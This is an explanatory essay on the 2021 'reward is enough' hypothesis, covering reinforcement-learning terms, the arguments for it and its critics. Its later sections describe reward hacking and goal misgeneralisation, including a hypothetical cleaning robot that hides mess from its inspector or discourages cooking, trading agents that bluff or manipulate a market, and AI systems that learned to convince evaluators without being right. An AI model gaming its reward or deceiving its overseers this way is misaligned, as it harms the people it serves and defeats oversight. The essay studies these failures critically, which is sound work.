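# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and whether rich environments make simple rewards sufficient

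## What the 2021 hypothesis says

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that one generic objective, the pursuit of reward, could account for all the abilities that make up intelligence. Researchers had often treated perception, language and social skill as separate problems, each with its own objective. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI laboratory DeepMind put the hypothesis forward in *Reward is enough* (2021). They reason that an agent cannot collect much reward in a complicated world unless it can perceive, remember, plan and deal with others, so pursuing reward leads it to develop those abilities.

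Critics replied within months. Some doubted that a simple reward could produce such abilities, and others asked whether a system that had them would do what its designers wanted. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. Discussing either requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent tries actions and changes its behavior to receive more reward.

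### Agents, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) reinforcement learning textbook, explains the basic terms with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The agent is the part of the robot that learns and chooses whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to the charger. The environment is everything else, including the office, the people in it, and the robot's own motors and sensors. At each step the agent observes its situation (here, only whether the battery is high or low), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

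A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. For example, "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. Training changes the policy based on the rewards it leads to.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the total of the rewards over time. A robot with no fixed end date could run up an infinite total, so the usual definition counts later rewards for less:

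Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onwards, each R is the reward at a later step, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose the battery is low, waiting brings in one can per step, and a search on a full battery brings in three cans but drains it. With γ at 0.9, always waiting has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Alternating between recharging and searching has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0 + 0.729 × 3 + …, or about 14.2, so it is the better policy. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and waiting is better because recharging brings in no cans. The two policies tie when γ is 0.5. The best behaviour therefore depends on the discount rate, even though the reward is the same throughout. It would also change if the office had more cans, or fewer people willing to bring them to the robot.

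Rewards in this framework are always single numbers, or scalars, and Silver and colleagues adopt the same definition. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) confirmed this from the text before arguing against it in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. That is a convention of the theory, and it need not hold for a real system with access to the computer that calculates its reward.

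### The hypothesis and its two neighbours

"Reward is enough" proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Subserving means helping to achieve something, as a squirrel's memory helps it find buried nuts.

The hypothesis is that abilities appear because the environment makes them necessary for some other, more practical goal, without each ability being rewarded separately. The looser claim that any behaviour maximises some reward is almost empty, because a designer can always choose a reward to fit the behaviour, such as rewarding an agent for each object it names correctly. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they intend something "much stronger". They also expect many different rewards to lead to much the same abilities, so the choice of reward may matter little to whether intelligence appears.

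The hypothesis therefore depends mostly on the environment being rich, meaning so varied and complex that scoring well demands many different abilities. More exactly, Silver and colleagues require that it contain far more potentially useful knowledge than the agent can store, so designers cannot build in all the answers in advance and the agent has to learn the ones its own circumstances call for. By this standard the natural world is rich and the game of Go is simple. The hypothesis still allows for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues count such knowledge as something that evolution, or a designer, supplies in the service of reward.

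Discussions of the paper often mix this hypothesis with two other claims.

The older reward hypothesis holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received from outside. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote that it "should not be confused" with their own reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one such goal. A person can hold either hypothesis without the other. For example, someone might think that rewards can't represent certain human goals, but still expect that pursuing a goal they can represent, such as staying alive, would demand general intelligence in a hard enough world. Someone could also accept that rewards can represent every goal but doubt that the pursuit of food would ever produce language.

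In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They also point to a shorter argument from that hypothesis to artificial intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he is right, and if every goal can be expressed as maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning in general would mean building AI. This argument requires a method that works for any reward, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only one reward, provided that the environment is rich.

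The hypothesis concerns any agent that is good at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", whatever its internal design. Silver and colleagues add a conjecture about how to build one, which is that powerful trial-and-error learners placed in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They accept that in some environments every such learner would fail, and that the speed and extent of progress will depend on the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions. If the conjecture holds, they write, it gives "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can flexibly achieve many kinds of goal in many settings.

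The trial-and-error conjecture could fail even if the reward-is-enough hypothesis is true. The best possible policy for the office robot might include persuading the staff to buy more canned drinks, which would take language and some social skill, as the hypothesis predicts. But a learner that begins with random movements may never produce a sentence, and so may never find out that speaking can increase its reward. Sutton made this distinction in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). When the psychologist Stephen Hanson complained that the paper had left out how an agent builds an internal model of the world, Sutton answered that the paper was about the problem, and that reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution".

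Readers can easily confuse the claims. *Agent-centric learning* (2025), for instance, describes the hypothesis as the view that maximising reward is a sufficient objective for developing general intelligence, which leaves unclear whether the objective or the learning is sufficient. The 2021 paper contributes to the confusion because its discussion of general intelligence concludes that reward maximisation "should therefore be enough to yield" an artificial version, while the next section, on learning agents, offers only a conjecture. In the same interview, Sutton went further and said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". On that reading, hardly any evidence could count against the hypothesis. Experiments can test the trial-and-error conjecture and the prediction that agents develop more abilities from the same simple reward in richer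 environments.

### Sutton's 2004 statement and AlphaZero

Sutton came to the subject from the study of animal learning, and told AIhub he had been amazed that AI research had no real place for reward and penalty. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a 2023 discussion with Sutton, dates Sutton's statement of the reward hypothesis to 2004. Sutton and Barto say in their textbook that the computer scientist Michael Littman suggested it to them. Sutton has said that he needed many years to become comfortable with the idea.

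The other ingredient was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It started from random play and knew only the rules of each game. It received a reward only at the end of a game, which was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For each position, a neural network gave a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the final result. The program used both to search ahead while it played against itself. After each game, training reduced the squared difference between the estimates and the actual result, and moved the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search had favoured. The program thus learned to judge positions throughout a game from a single number at the end. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional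 program, after four hours of training, and when fully trained it lost none of 100 games against it. The same algorithm also mastered shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

"Reward is enough" (2021) emphasizes how AlphaZero's skills fitted together. Earlier Go researchers had studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately, using a different formal method for each, and had struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these as an integrated whole from a single reward for winning. Silver and colleagues extrapolate that if this reward was enough in an environment as simple as Go, rewards in richer environments could yield further abilities, perhaps eventually all of them.

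Extrapolating from Go to the natural world is a long step. A program can play Go against itself as often as its hardware allows, under rules that never change, and neither condition holds in the natural world. Board games are also unusual because the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the designers want.

### Two gaps between intention and behaviour

Outside board games, what the designers want and what the agent ends up pursuing can come apart in two places.

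The intent–reward gap is the difference between what the designers intend and what the reward function rewards. Sutton and Barto warn about it with an example from chess. A designer who wants to help the agent along might reward it for capturing pieces, and the agent might then find a way to capture pieces even if it loses the game. The reward for captures is a proxy reward, which stands in for the real goal but matches it only partly. The office robot also has a proxy reward. Its designers presumably want a tidy office, but they reward it for collecting cans, so it would score very well if it persuaded the staff to drink more from cans. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. It also happens in real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems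 better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them better at being right.

The reward–aim gap is the difference between what an agent is rewarded for and the aim it learns. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still went to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that nothing was wrong with the reward, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. "Collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour one aim over the other. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

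*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these two failures as the possible sources of misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with those of its developers. The two failures need different remedies. A more careful reward would not have helped the coin agent, whose reward was already correct, and more varied training games would not help a chess agent that earns its reward by capturing pieces. Both failures can occur in the same system.

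The 2021 paper is about ability and does not discuss safety. Silver and colleagues consider the designer's choice of reward only in terms of whether intelligence will emerge, and they conclude that almost any reward will do, even one for collecting round pebbles. They come closest to the intent–reward gap when they note that people can supply the reward themselves, through inspection, ratings or spoken comments, and so pursue goals too vague to write down. They do not ask what a capable agent might do to get a good rating. Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if a scalar reward is enough to produce general intelligence, nobody should build it that way, because the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour is too high.

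## The case that simple rewards in rich environments are enough

Silver and colleagues base the hypothesis on the claim that, in an environment as complex as an animal's, obtaining even a simple reward such as food requires sophisticated abilities. They argue that this one goal therefore contains many smaller goals, which designers do not have to list.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

Silver and colleagues first apply the hypothesis to a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts and get hold of them, even though nuts vary in shape and lie among leaves and branches, and its own body changes with age and injury. Food runs short in winter, so it also has to choose hiding places and remember them months later. Other animals steal hidden nuts, so a squirrel that can mislead them about where its nuts are will eat better. The squirrel therefore benefits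 from perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social skill, though the reward measures none of them.

Much of this comes from maximising cumulative reward instead of only the next reward. A squirrel that cared only about the next minute would eat each nut where it found it, and wouldn't need to hide nuts or remember where they were.

The pebble collector is a more extreme case, because its reward seems to have nothing to do with intelligence. It receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To begin with, it must tell round pebbles from other stones, pick them up and find its way to a beach. When the easy pebbles run out, it does better if it understands how waves and tides move them. One agent can carry only so much, so it gains from persuading people to help and from using tools and vehicles. Beaches hold a limited supply, so it gains again from quarrying rock, shaping new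 pebbles and inventing better ways to do both. Eventually it might found a company. (Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that consumes everything in reach to make paperclips.)

On this view, language would also develop because it helps an agent gain reward. An agent that understands a warning shout can avoid harm, and one that can make requests can get others to fetch things. Negotiating for food or the lease on a quarry takes much more skill with language. General intelligence, which researchers often measure with a collection of separate tasks, would come from a long life in a single varied environment, because the agent keeps needing to meet new subgoals to gain the same reward.

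### Why the choice of reward might matter little

If an agent's abilities depend mainly on its environment, many different rewards should produce similar abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring, or minimised its pain, would still have to see, move and handle objects. Silver and colleagues make the same point about a kitchen robot, which would have to recognise utensils and deal with the people in the room whether it was rewarded for cleanliness, the user's healthy eating or the user's approval. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", so designers need not search for a special reward that produces it.

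This claim applies to many rewards, but not all. An agent rewarded for standing still needs almost no ability in any environment, and a squirrel rewarded for eating needs little if it lives in a cage with a full bowl. The reward has to stay hard to obtain as the agent improves. Collecting pebbles is a good example because there is always another one to collect.

The abilities that different agents share may also be rather basic. Silver and colleagues themselves expect good agents to have perception, movement and memory in common, but expect more specialised skills to depend on each agent's environment and reward. They attribute echolocation in bats, whale song and tool use in chimpanzees to such differences.

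### One goal in place of many

Silver and colleagues also think that a single goal explains abilities better than a separate objective for each. For example, a researcher could define the ability to tell crocodiles from logs as the share of pictures an animal labels correctly, but this doesn't explain why the animal needs the ability. The goal of staying alive explains that need, and it also determines how much each mistake matters and how often a second look is worth the energy. Mistaking a crocodile for a log, for instance, is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker.

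Social skill is another example. Game theorists often define good play as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against the strongest opponents. An agent that maximises reward against the opponents it actually meets can do better by exploiting their mistakes.

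A single goal also determines how abilities fit together. If engineers train vision, speech and movement separately, they still have to decide when the machine should look, talk or act. With one reward, the gains and losses from each can be measured in the same units. For example, a farmer who spends time talking about farming has less time to work the farm, and can judge by the harvest whether the conversation was worth it.

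Vamplew and colleagues reply that describing a squirrel as a maximiser of "survival" does not explain how its reward works, or help anyone build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. They are right, and this limits the explanation's practical value. Sutton answers, in the AIhub conversation with Hanson, that reward belongs to a different level of explanation. He draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the algorithm it uses and from its physical machinery. Sutton thinks AI researchers have argued about algorithms and neglected the first level, where he places reinforcement learning. He adds that an agent needs a model of the world to get reward, so reward drives it to create one.

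### Other routes to intelligence

The hypothesis that reward is enough leaves open other routes to intelligence, and Silver and colleagues consider several. Supervised learning trains a system on examples that people have labelled or demonstrated. They grant that enough human data might conceivably produce all the abilities of human intelligence. But they object that a system trained this way may not go beyond what people already do, and cannot optimise for non-human goals in non-human environments. Learning to predict, without labels, helps an agent understand what it observes but does not give it a way to choose actions.

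"Reward is Enough" makes a similar objection to offline learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Such a record is enough only for problems that someone in it has already largely solved. Footage of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that keeps acting can correct its own mistakes and find methods that no record contains. This is a good argument for adding interaction, but not against starting from human data.

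Silver and colleagues treat evolution as an instance of their hypothesis, with reproductive success as the reward, and mutation and the mixing of genes as the method. A machine could have a different goal and method. They suggest that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial and error, guided by an internal reward, explains how that brain develops into an adult's. The internal reward need not match what evolution selects for. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, animals pursue food, drink, sex and company, and reproduction follows from these without the animal representing it as a goal.

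The last worry is that a single number, which may stay at zero for long stretches, gives an agent too little to learn from. Silver and colleagues answer that the agent can learn from everything it observes, including other agents, and can build its own more frequent signals. The most important is the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Sutton explained the idea to Hanson using chess. A player gets no reward until the game ends, but senses after every move whether they are doing better or worse, and can learn from changes in that sense. This helps when rewards are rare but not when they never come, and Silver and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that an agent facing an endless stream of experience cannot learn without some feedback along the way.

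### Must a high-scoring agent have these abilities?

The examples make it plausible that certain abilities would help an agent, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that an agent cannot maximise reward without them. In 2021 this stronger claim rested on examples, and mathematicians have since proved parts of it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one place and then another. They assumed only that the agent's success rate is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible agent's. They proved that such an agent's choices contain a world model, meaning the information needed to predict the results of each action.

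The proof infers probabilities from an agent's choices between tasks, which work like bets. Suppose a squirrel's jump to a certain branch succeeds 70% of the time. Before making 100 jumps, the squirrel must choose whether its task is to land no more than 60 of them or to land more than 60. The second is the better choice. If the threshold is 80, the first is better, and a competent agent will switch at around 70. Anyone who offers it a range of thresholds can infer the probability from the point where it switches. Repeating this for every action in every situation recovers the whole model.

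The accuracy of the recovered model depends on how good the agent is:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action has a given result, and P̂ is the estimate taken from the agent's choices. The largest number of consecutive subgoals the agent can handle is n, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51, and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. So agents that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate models. The bound gives no information when n is 1. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent can be perfect at goals about the next moment without any world model, which fits the squirrel that eats every nut as soon as it finds it.

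They also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the method's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem supports only part of the 2021 argument. It covers prediction, but not language or social skill. It shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and follow many different instructions, whereas the pebble collector has one reward and receives no instructions. Silver and colleagues would say that earning one reward in a rich environment involves many subgoals, so the agent faces many tasks anyway. That is plausible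 for the pebble collector, but it is a further assumption.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that agents need only do well on average over a set of prediction tasks, and that agents that see only part of their environment must keep something like beliefs in memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that, more like a squirrel, receive no explicit statement of their task and observe only their own history, so any knowledge they have of the world must be in their memory. But Nayebi also stresses that good performance forces an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. For example, a pebble collector has to understand tides if they affect its haul, but it doesn't have to understand music.

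The agent's size also matters. Silver and colleagues define an agent as having limited memory and computing power, so maximising reward means doing as well as those limits allow. The best policy for a very small pebble collector may be to walk up and down one beach forever. Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, raises a related objection in *Reward is not enough* (2022). He observes that plants make up the largest share of the Earth's living matter, with bacteria a distant second, though neither has a brain. If reproduction is the reward and the natural world is the environment, maximising reward has often not required intelligence.

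Silver and colleagues have a reply, because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. An oak and a squirrel in the same wood therefore have different environments, and the oak's may not require memory. The reply works, but it means that an environment is rich only relative to an agent's body and capacity.

### Whether training can produce such an agent

Even a complete proof of the necessity step would apply only to agents that already score well. Silver and colleagues write that if an agent can continually improve its reward, the abilities its environment repeatedly requires must eventually appear. Continual improvement is a strong condition, because a pebble collector that works one beach well may have to give up pebbles for months while it learns to negotiate, and an agent that improves in small steps may never accept that loss.

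In *DeepMind scientists* (2021), an article on the technology website TechTalks, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat said that trial and error might be enough with unlimited time, but so might monkeys at typewriters. In a longer reply on the same site, *Building artificial intelligence*, he argues that reward can only select among behaviours that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. In his view, AlphaZero's designers supplied much of what it needed, including the rules, the list of possible moves and a method of searching through them, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game.

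The best answer to Roitblat's objection is that an agent can build new behaviour out of a fixed set of simple actions. A person has a limited number of muscles and can make a limited number of sounds, yet combines them to make tools and sentences. Silver and colleagues describe language as long sequences of actions chosen for their effect on others. Reward therefore does not have to create the simple actions. But something still has to find the useful combinations among an enormous number of useless ones. The objection therefore stands against the conjecture about learning, though not against the claim about what a successful agent must be able to do.

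### Whether the hypothesis is too vague to test

Roitblat's more serious charge is that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at goals by reward, so the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence has very little content. Roitblat compares it to the explanation in Molière's play that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton's remark to Hanson that a general reward maximiser is intelligent "almost by definition" gives the charge some support.

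The objection succeeds against the general definition but is weaker against the claims about particular abilities. Researchers can test memory, object recognition or the use of language without mentioning reward, so whether an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would learn to talk is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

Roitblat adds that explanations based on reward are too easy to find after the fact. He cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who warned against assuming that every feature of an organism exists because it was useful. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where its arches meet. Artists decorated the spandrels, but they exist only because arches leave gaps. Some mental abilities may likewise be by-products.

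The philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks that she was inclined to see the paper as a milestone. She also noted that animals put themselves in great danger to protect their young, and suggested a reward for "me-and-mine" in place of a purely selfish one. Her amendment is sensible, but if researchers may change the reward whenever an animal does something unexpected, no animal's behaviour can count against the hypothesis.

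The remedy is to specify the reward first. This is impossible for a squirrel because nobody knows exactly what its reward is, but the designer of an artificial agent writes the reward down before training begins. Artificial agents are therefore a better test of the hypothesis than animals.

The environment also needs a description that does not depend on the result. If "rich" means that high scores demand many abilities, the argument is true by definition. The 2021 paper avoids this by requiring that the environment contain more useful knowledge than the agent can store, but that criterion does not bring in every ability. An endless maze of tunnels, each with its own traps, would meet it, yet an agent alone in the maze would have no use for language. A testable version of the hypothesis would have to specify the other agents, tools and dangers in the environment, and predict which abilities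 each will produce. Bowling and colleagues made the older reward hypothesis precise in a comparable way, though it began as an equally informal sentence. The theorems about world models are a start on doing the same for the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

### Whether the hypothesis revives behaviourism

Behaviourism was the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Its best-known advocate, B. F. Skinner, extended this to language in *Verbal Behavior*, which the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked in a 1959 review. One of Chomsky's complaints resembles Roitblat's. If a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner assumes that some feature of the painting led to a reward for that word in the past, but he would have assumed the same if the person had said "crooked".

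Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of language as reward maximisation goes back to behaviourism. They say that reinforcement learning differs because the agent can construct and use an internal state. Glukhov thinks this defence fails, because even radical behaviourists accepted that organisms have internal states. They held that these states are by-products, and that an organism's genes and history of reinforcement explain its behaviour. Stimuli, responses and reinforcement correspond closely to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning.

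Reinforcement learning resembles behaviourism in looking for the origin of an ability in the environment and in the consequences of action, but the two differ over what happens inside the agent. Sutton told Hanson that reinforcement learning researchers study the algorithms by which a mind builds things, and are "not behaviourists" in the sense of limiting themselves to what is external, though he admitted that he had not studied the old controversy carefully. An adequate account of AlphaZero's play, for example, must include the program's learned estimates and its search. Pursuing long-term reward also requires some inner states. A theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent that behaves successfully must contain a model of the world.

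Language remains the harder case. Hanson raised the example of a child who says "we go to the store" and keeps saying it after being corrected, which makes it hard to identify the reward that teaches grammar. The 2021 paper locates the reward in what speech achieves, such as getting food or avoiding danger. That explains why a child would want to speak, but it is much less clear that it explains grammar, because a child who says "we go to the store" is usually understood.

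### What abilities reveal about goals

If many rewards lead to much the same abilities, an agent's abilities are weak evidence of its goal, a consequence of robustness that Silver and colleagues do not discuss. Two machines on the same stretch of coast, one rewarded for collecting round pebbles and the other for clearing litter, would both learn the tides, drive trucks and negotiate with the local council. Tests of their driving or conversation would not tell them apart. An observer would learn more by leaving each of them alone on a litter-free beach covered in round pebbles, where only the first would have anything to collect.

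Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is difficult even in theory. Richens and colleagues explain that it requires both the agent's policy and a model of its environment. Earlier work found that an observer can fully determine the reward only by knowing the best policy in several environments. Good performance in one environment can fit more than one goal, so designers whose system becomes a skilled driver and negotiator know that training made it capable, but they still know very little about whether it has the goal they intended.

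## The objection that rich environments also reward unintended behaviour

The critics' strongest argument accepts that reward is enough for intelligence. If an agent learns to plan, persuade and build by pursuing a simple reward in a rich environment, it will use those abilities to get the reward as its designers wrote it. The best way to do so may be one they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The richness that gives the agent reasons to develop these abilities also gives it more ways to earn reward without doing what anyone wanted.

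### From pebbles to paperclips

The 2021 paper presents the pebble collector's progress from gathering pebbles on a beach to founding a company as a good outcome. Vamplew and colleagues find it "strikingly similar" to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to produce paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. The AI does this because people and their property are useful for making paperclips, and it need not hate anyone. Most of the pebble collector's skills could cause harm in the same way. For example, an agent that can persuade people to carry pebbles can also trick them into it, and it gets no less reward for quarrying rock under a village than for quarrying elsewhere.

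The comparison also assumes that the agent is powerful enough to get its way. People can refuse to work for a pebble collector with roughly human abilities, take it to court or switch it off, so paying wages and obeying the law may be its best strategy. The 2021 paper predicts general intelligence, which does not by itself give an agent that much power.

Vamplew and colleagues also give an example that does not require superintelligence, a smart grid in which software agents could store and trade the green energy that households generate. Each agent's main goal is to keep its own household comfortable and its bills low, in competition with the others. An agent might earn the most reward by submitting bluff bids or manipulating the market, which they regard as unacceptable. The changing prices that make bluffing profitable also give agents a reason to learn how other traders behave, and a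 grid that bought and sold at a fixed price would remove both incentives.

They add that the pebble reward is unusually easy to provide, because it is simple to state and the agent gets feedback on every pebble. Problems that require general intelligence rarely come with such a reward, so somebody has to design one. They object that the 2021 paper offers no guidance on what it should be, and they propose using several rewards instead of one. Other safety researchers prefer agents that aim for a good enough score instead of the highest.

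### How more strategies can make the best one worse

The kitchen robot in the 2021 paper shows how having more options can lead an agent to behave in unintended ways. The robot is rewarded for cleanliness, and Silver and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a person could judge this by inspecting the kitchen occasionally. They expect the robot to learn enough language to predict mess from conversation, and enough social skill to encourage young children to make less of it. But the robot could also earn reward by hiding mess in cupboards that the inspector may not open, or by using its social skill to discourage the cook from cooking.

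Suppose each strategy has a score, which is the reward the robot collects, and an intended value, which is how much the household benefits. The numbers here are invented. Washing the dishes has a score of 8 and an intended value of 8. Hiding dirty dishes from the inspector scores 9, because it is quicker and the kitchen looks just as clean, but its value is only 1. Stopping people from cooking scores 10, because nobody makes any mess, and its value is −5 because the household goes hungry. Building a better dishwasher is an honest improvement, with a score and a value of 12. The robot always picks the highest score available to it:

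| Strategies available | Best-scoring strategy | Score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash dishes | Wash dishes | 8 | 8 |
| Wash or hide dishes | Hide dishes | 9 | 1 |
| Wash or hide dishes, or stop people cooking | Stop people cooking | 10 | −5 |
| All of these, or build a better dishwasher | Build a better dishwasher | 12 | 12 |

The best score can only rise or stay the same as the list grows. If S is a set of strategies and S′ is a larger set that includes all of S, then

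max score over S′ ≥ max score over S

because the robot can always fall back on its old strategy if nothing new beats it. No such rule holds for the intended value, because the robot does not use it to choose. In the table it falls from 8 to 1 and then to −5, before it rises to 12.

The final row matters to defenders of the hypothesis because rich environments contain honest improvements as well as tricks. But the dishwasher wins only because it has the highest score. If the inspector hardly noticed the difference and gave it 9.5, the robot would go on stopping people from cooking, even though the dishwasher option is worth 12 to the household. Whether a richer environment leads to a better outcome therefore depends on whether the reward ranks the best honest work above the best trick.

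The inequality also assumes that the old strategies keep their scores, but a richer environment may contain people who notice and report those strategies. If someone in the household told the inspector about the missing plates, the score for hiding them might drop from 9 to 3, and the extra complexity would have removed a loophole. Critics who count the loopholes in a complex world should therefore also count the people who might report them. However, a robot with more social skill has more ways to deal with those people.

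The list of strategies also grows when the robot becomes more capable, even if the kitchen stays the same. A weak robot may wash dishes reliably because it cannot do anything else, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a stronger robot with the same reward would do.

### When a proxy reward is safe

Designers might hope to find a reward that is simpler than what they really want but never leads the agent in the wrong direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

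J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) is its expected return under the true reward. Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, as when the kitchen robot switches from washing dishes to hiding them. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

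Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable with respect to the owner's true reward, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but cleaning an extra rewarded room makes up for that loss.

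Whether a reward can safely ignore differences in importance also depends on how large they are. A reward of 1 for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will wrongly prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a reward can safely leave out details if, taken together, they matter less than any one of the details it includes.

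This safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. Suppose two robots are scored with the reward that covers the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. One cleans only the kitchen every day. The other rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house if it rolls a six, and otherwise does nothing. The first robot gives the owner one clean room a day and earns no reward. The second averages half a clean room and a third of a point a day, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

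Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy increases the expected return on one while decreasing it on the other. They proved that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value.

The simplest proof places policies on a scale from worst to best, where each point in between is a weighted coin flip between the worst policy and the best. Under either reward, expected return rises steadily along the scale. Any other policy has the same expected return as some point on the scale under the proxy, and as some point under the true reward. If the two points differ, a mixture between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards are hackable. In the example, the scale runs from doing nothing to cleaning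 the whole house. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up for the owner and at the bottom for the proxy. The dice roller is a sixth of the way up under both rewards, so it beats cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy and loses to it under the owner's reward.

This version of the proof covers agents that can flip a coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument for agents that choose afresh at every step. They also show that considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness, does not help.

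A finite set of policies, such as the policies without randomness in a finite environment, allows a wider choice of unhackable proxies. Every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. The choice may still be narrow. In an environment with two situations and two actions, there are four policies without randomness. The proxy can treat two of them as equally good, but if it treats three as equal, it must treat all four as equal. The theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the reward a designer would naturally write down may not be one.

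The theorem makes no assumption about how the environment works, so hackability is not limited to rich environments. Richness can, however, change how much harm the agent can do and how far the score can diverge from the intended value.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that a reward must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, which conflicts with the 2021 paper's relaxed attitude to the choice of reward. A reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is always hackable when treated as a proxy for those values. Because encoding broad values may be too difficult, they recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or using methods that do not maximise a reward.

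They also admit that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts every disagreement between two rewards, including harmless ones. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable under this definition because a robot that solved climate change would earn little reward and do enormous good. But a robot is unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. Calling a reward hackable means only that hacking is possible, and only experiments can show how often it happens.

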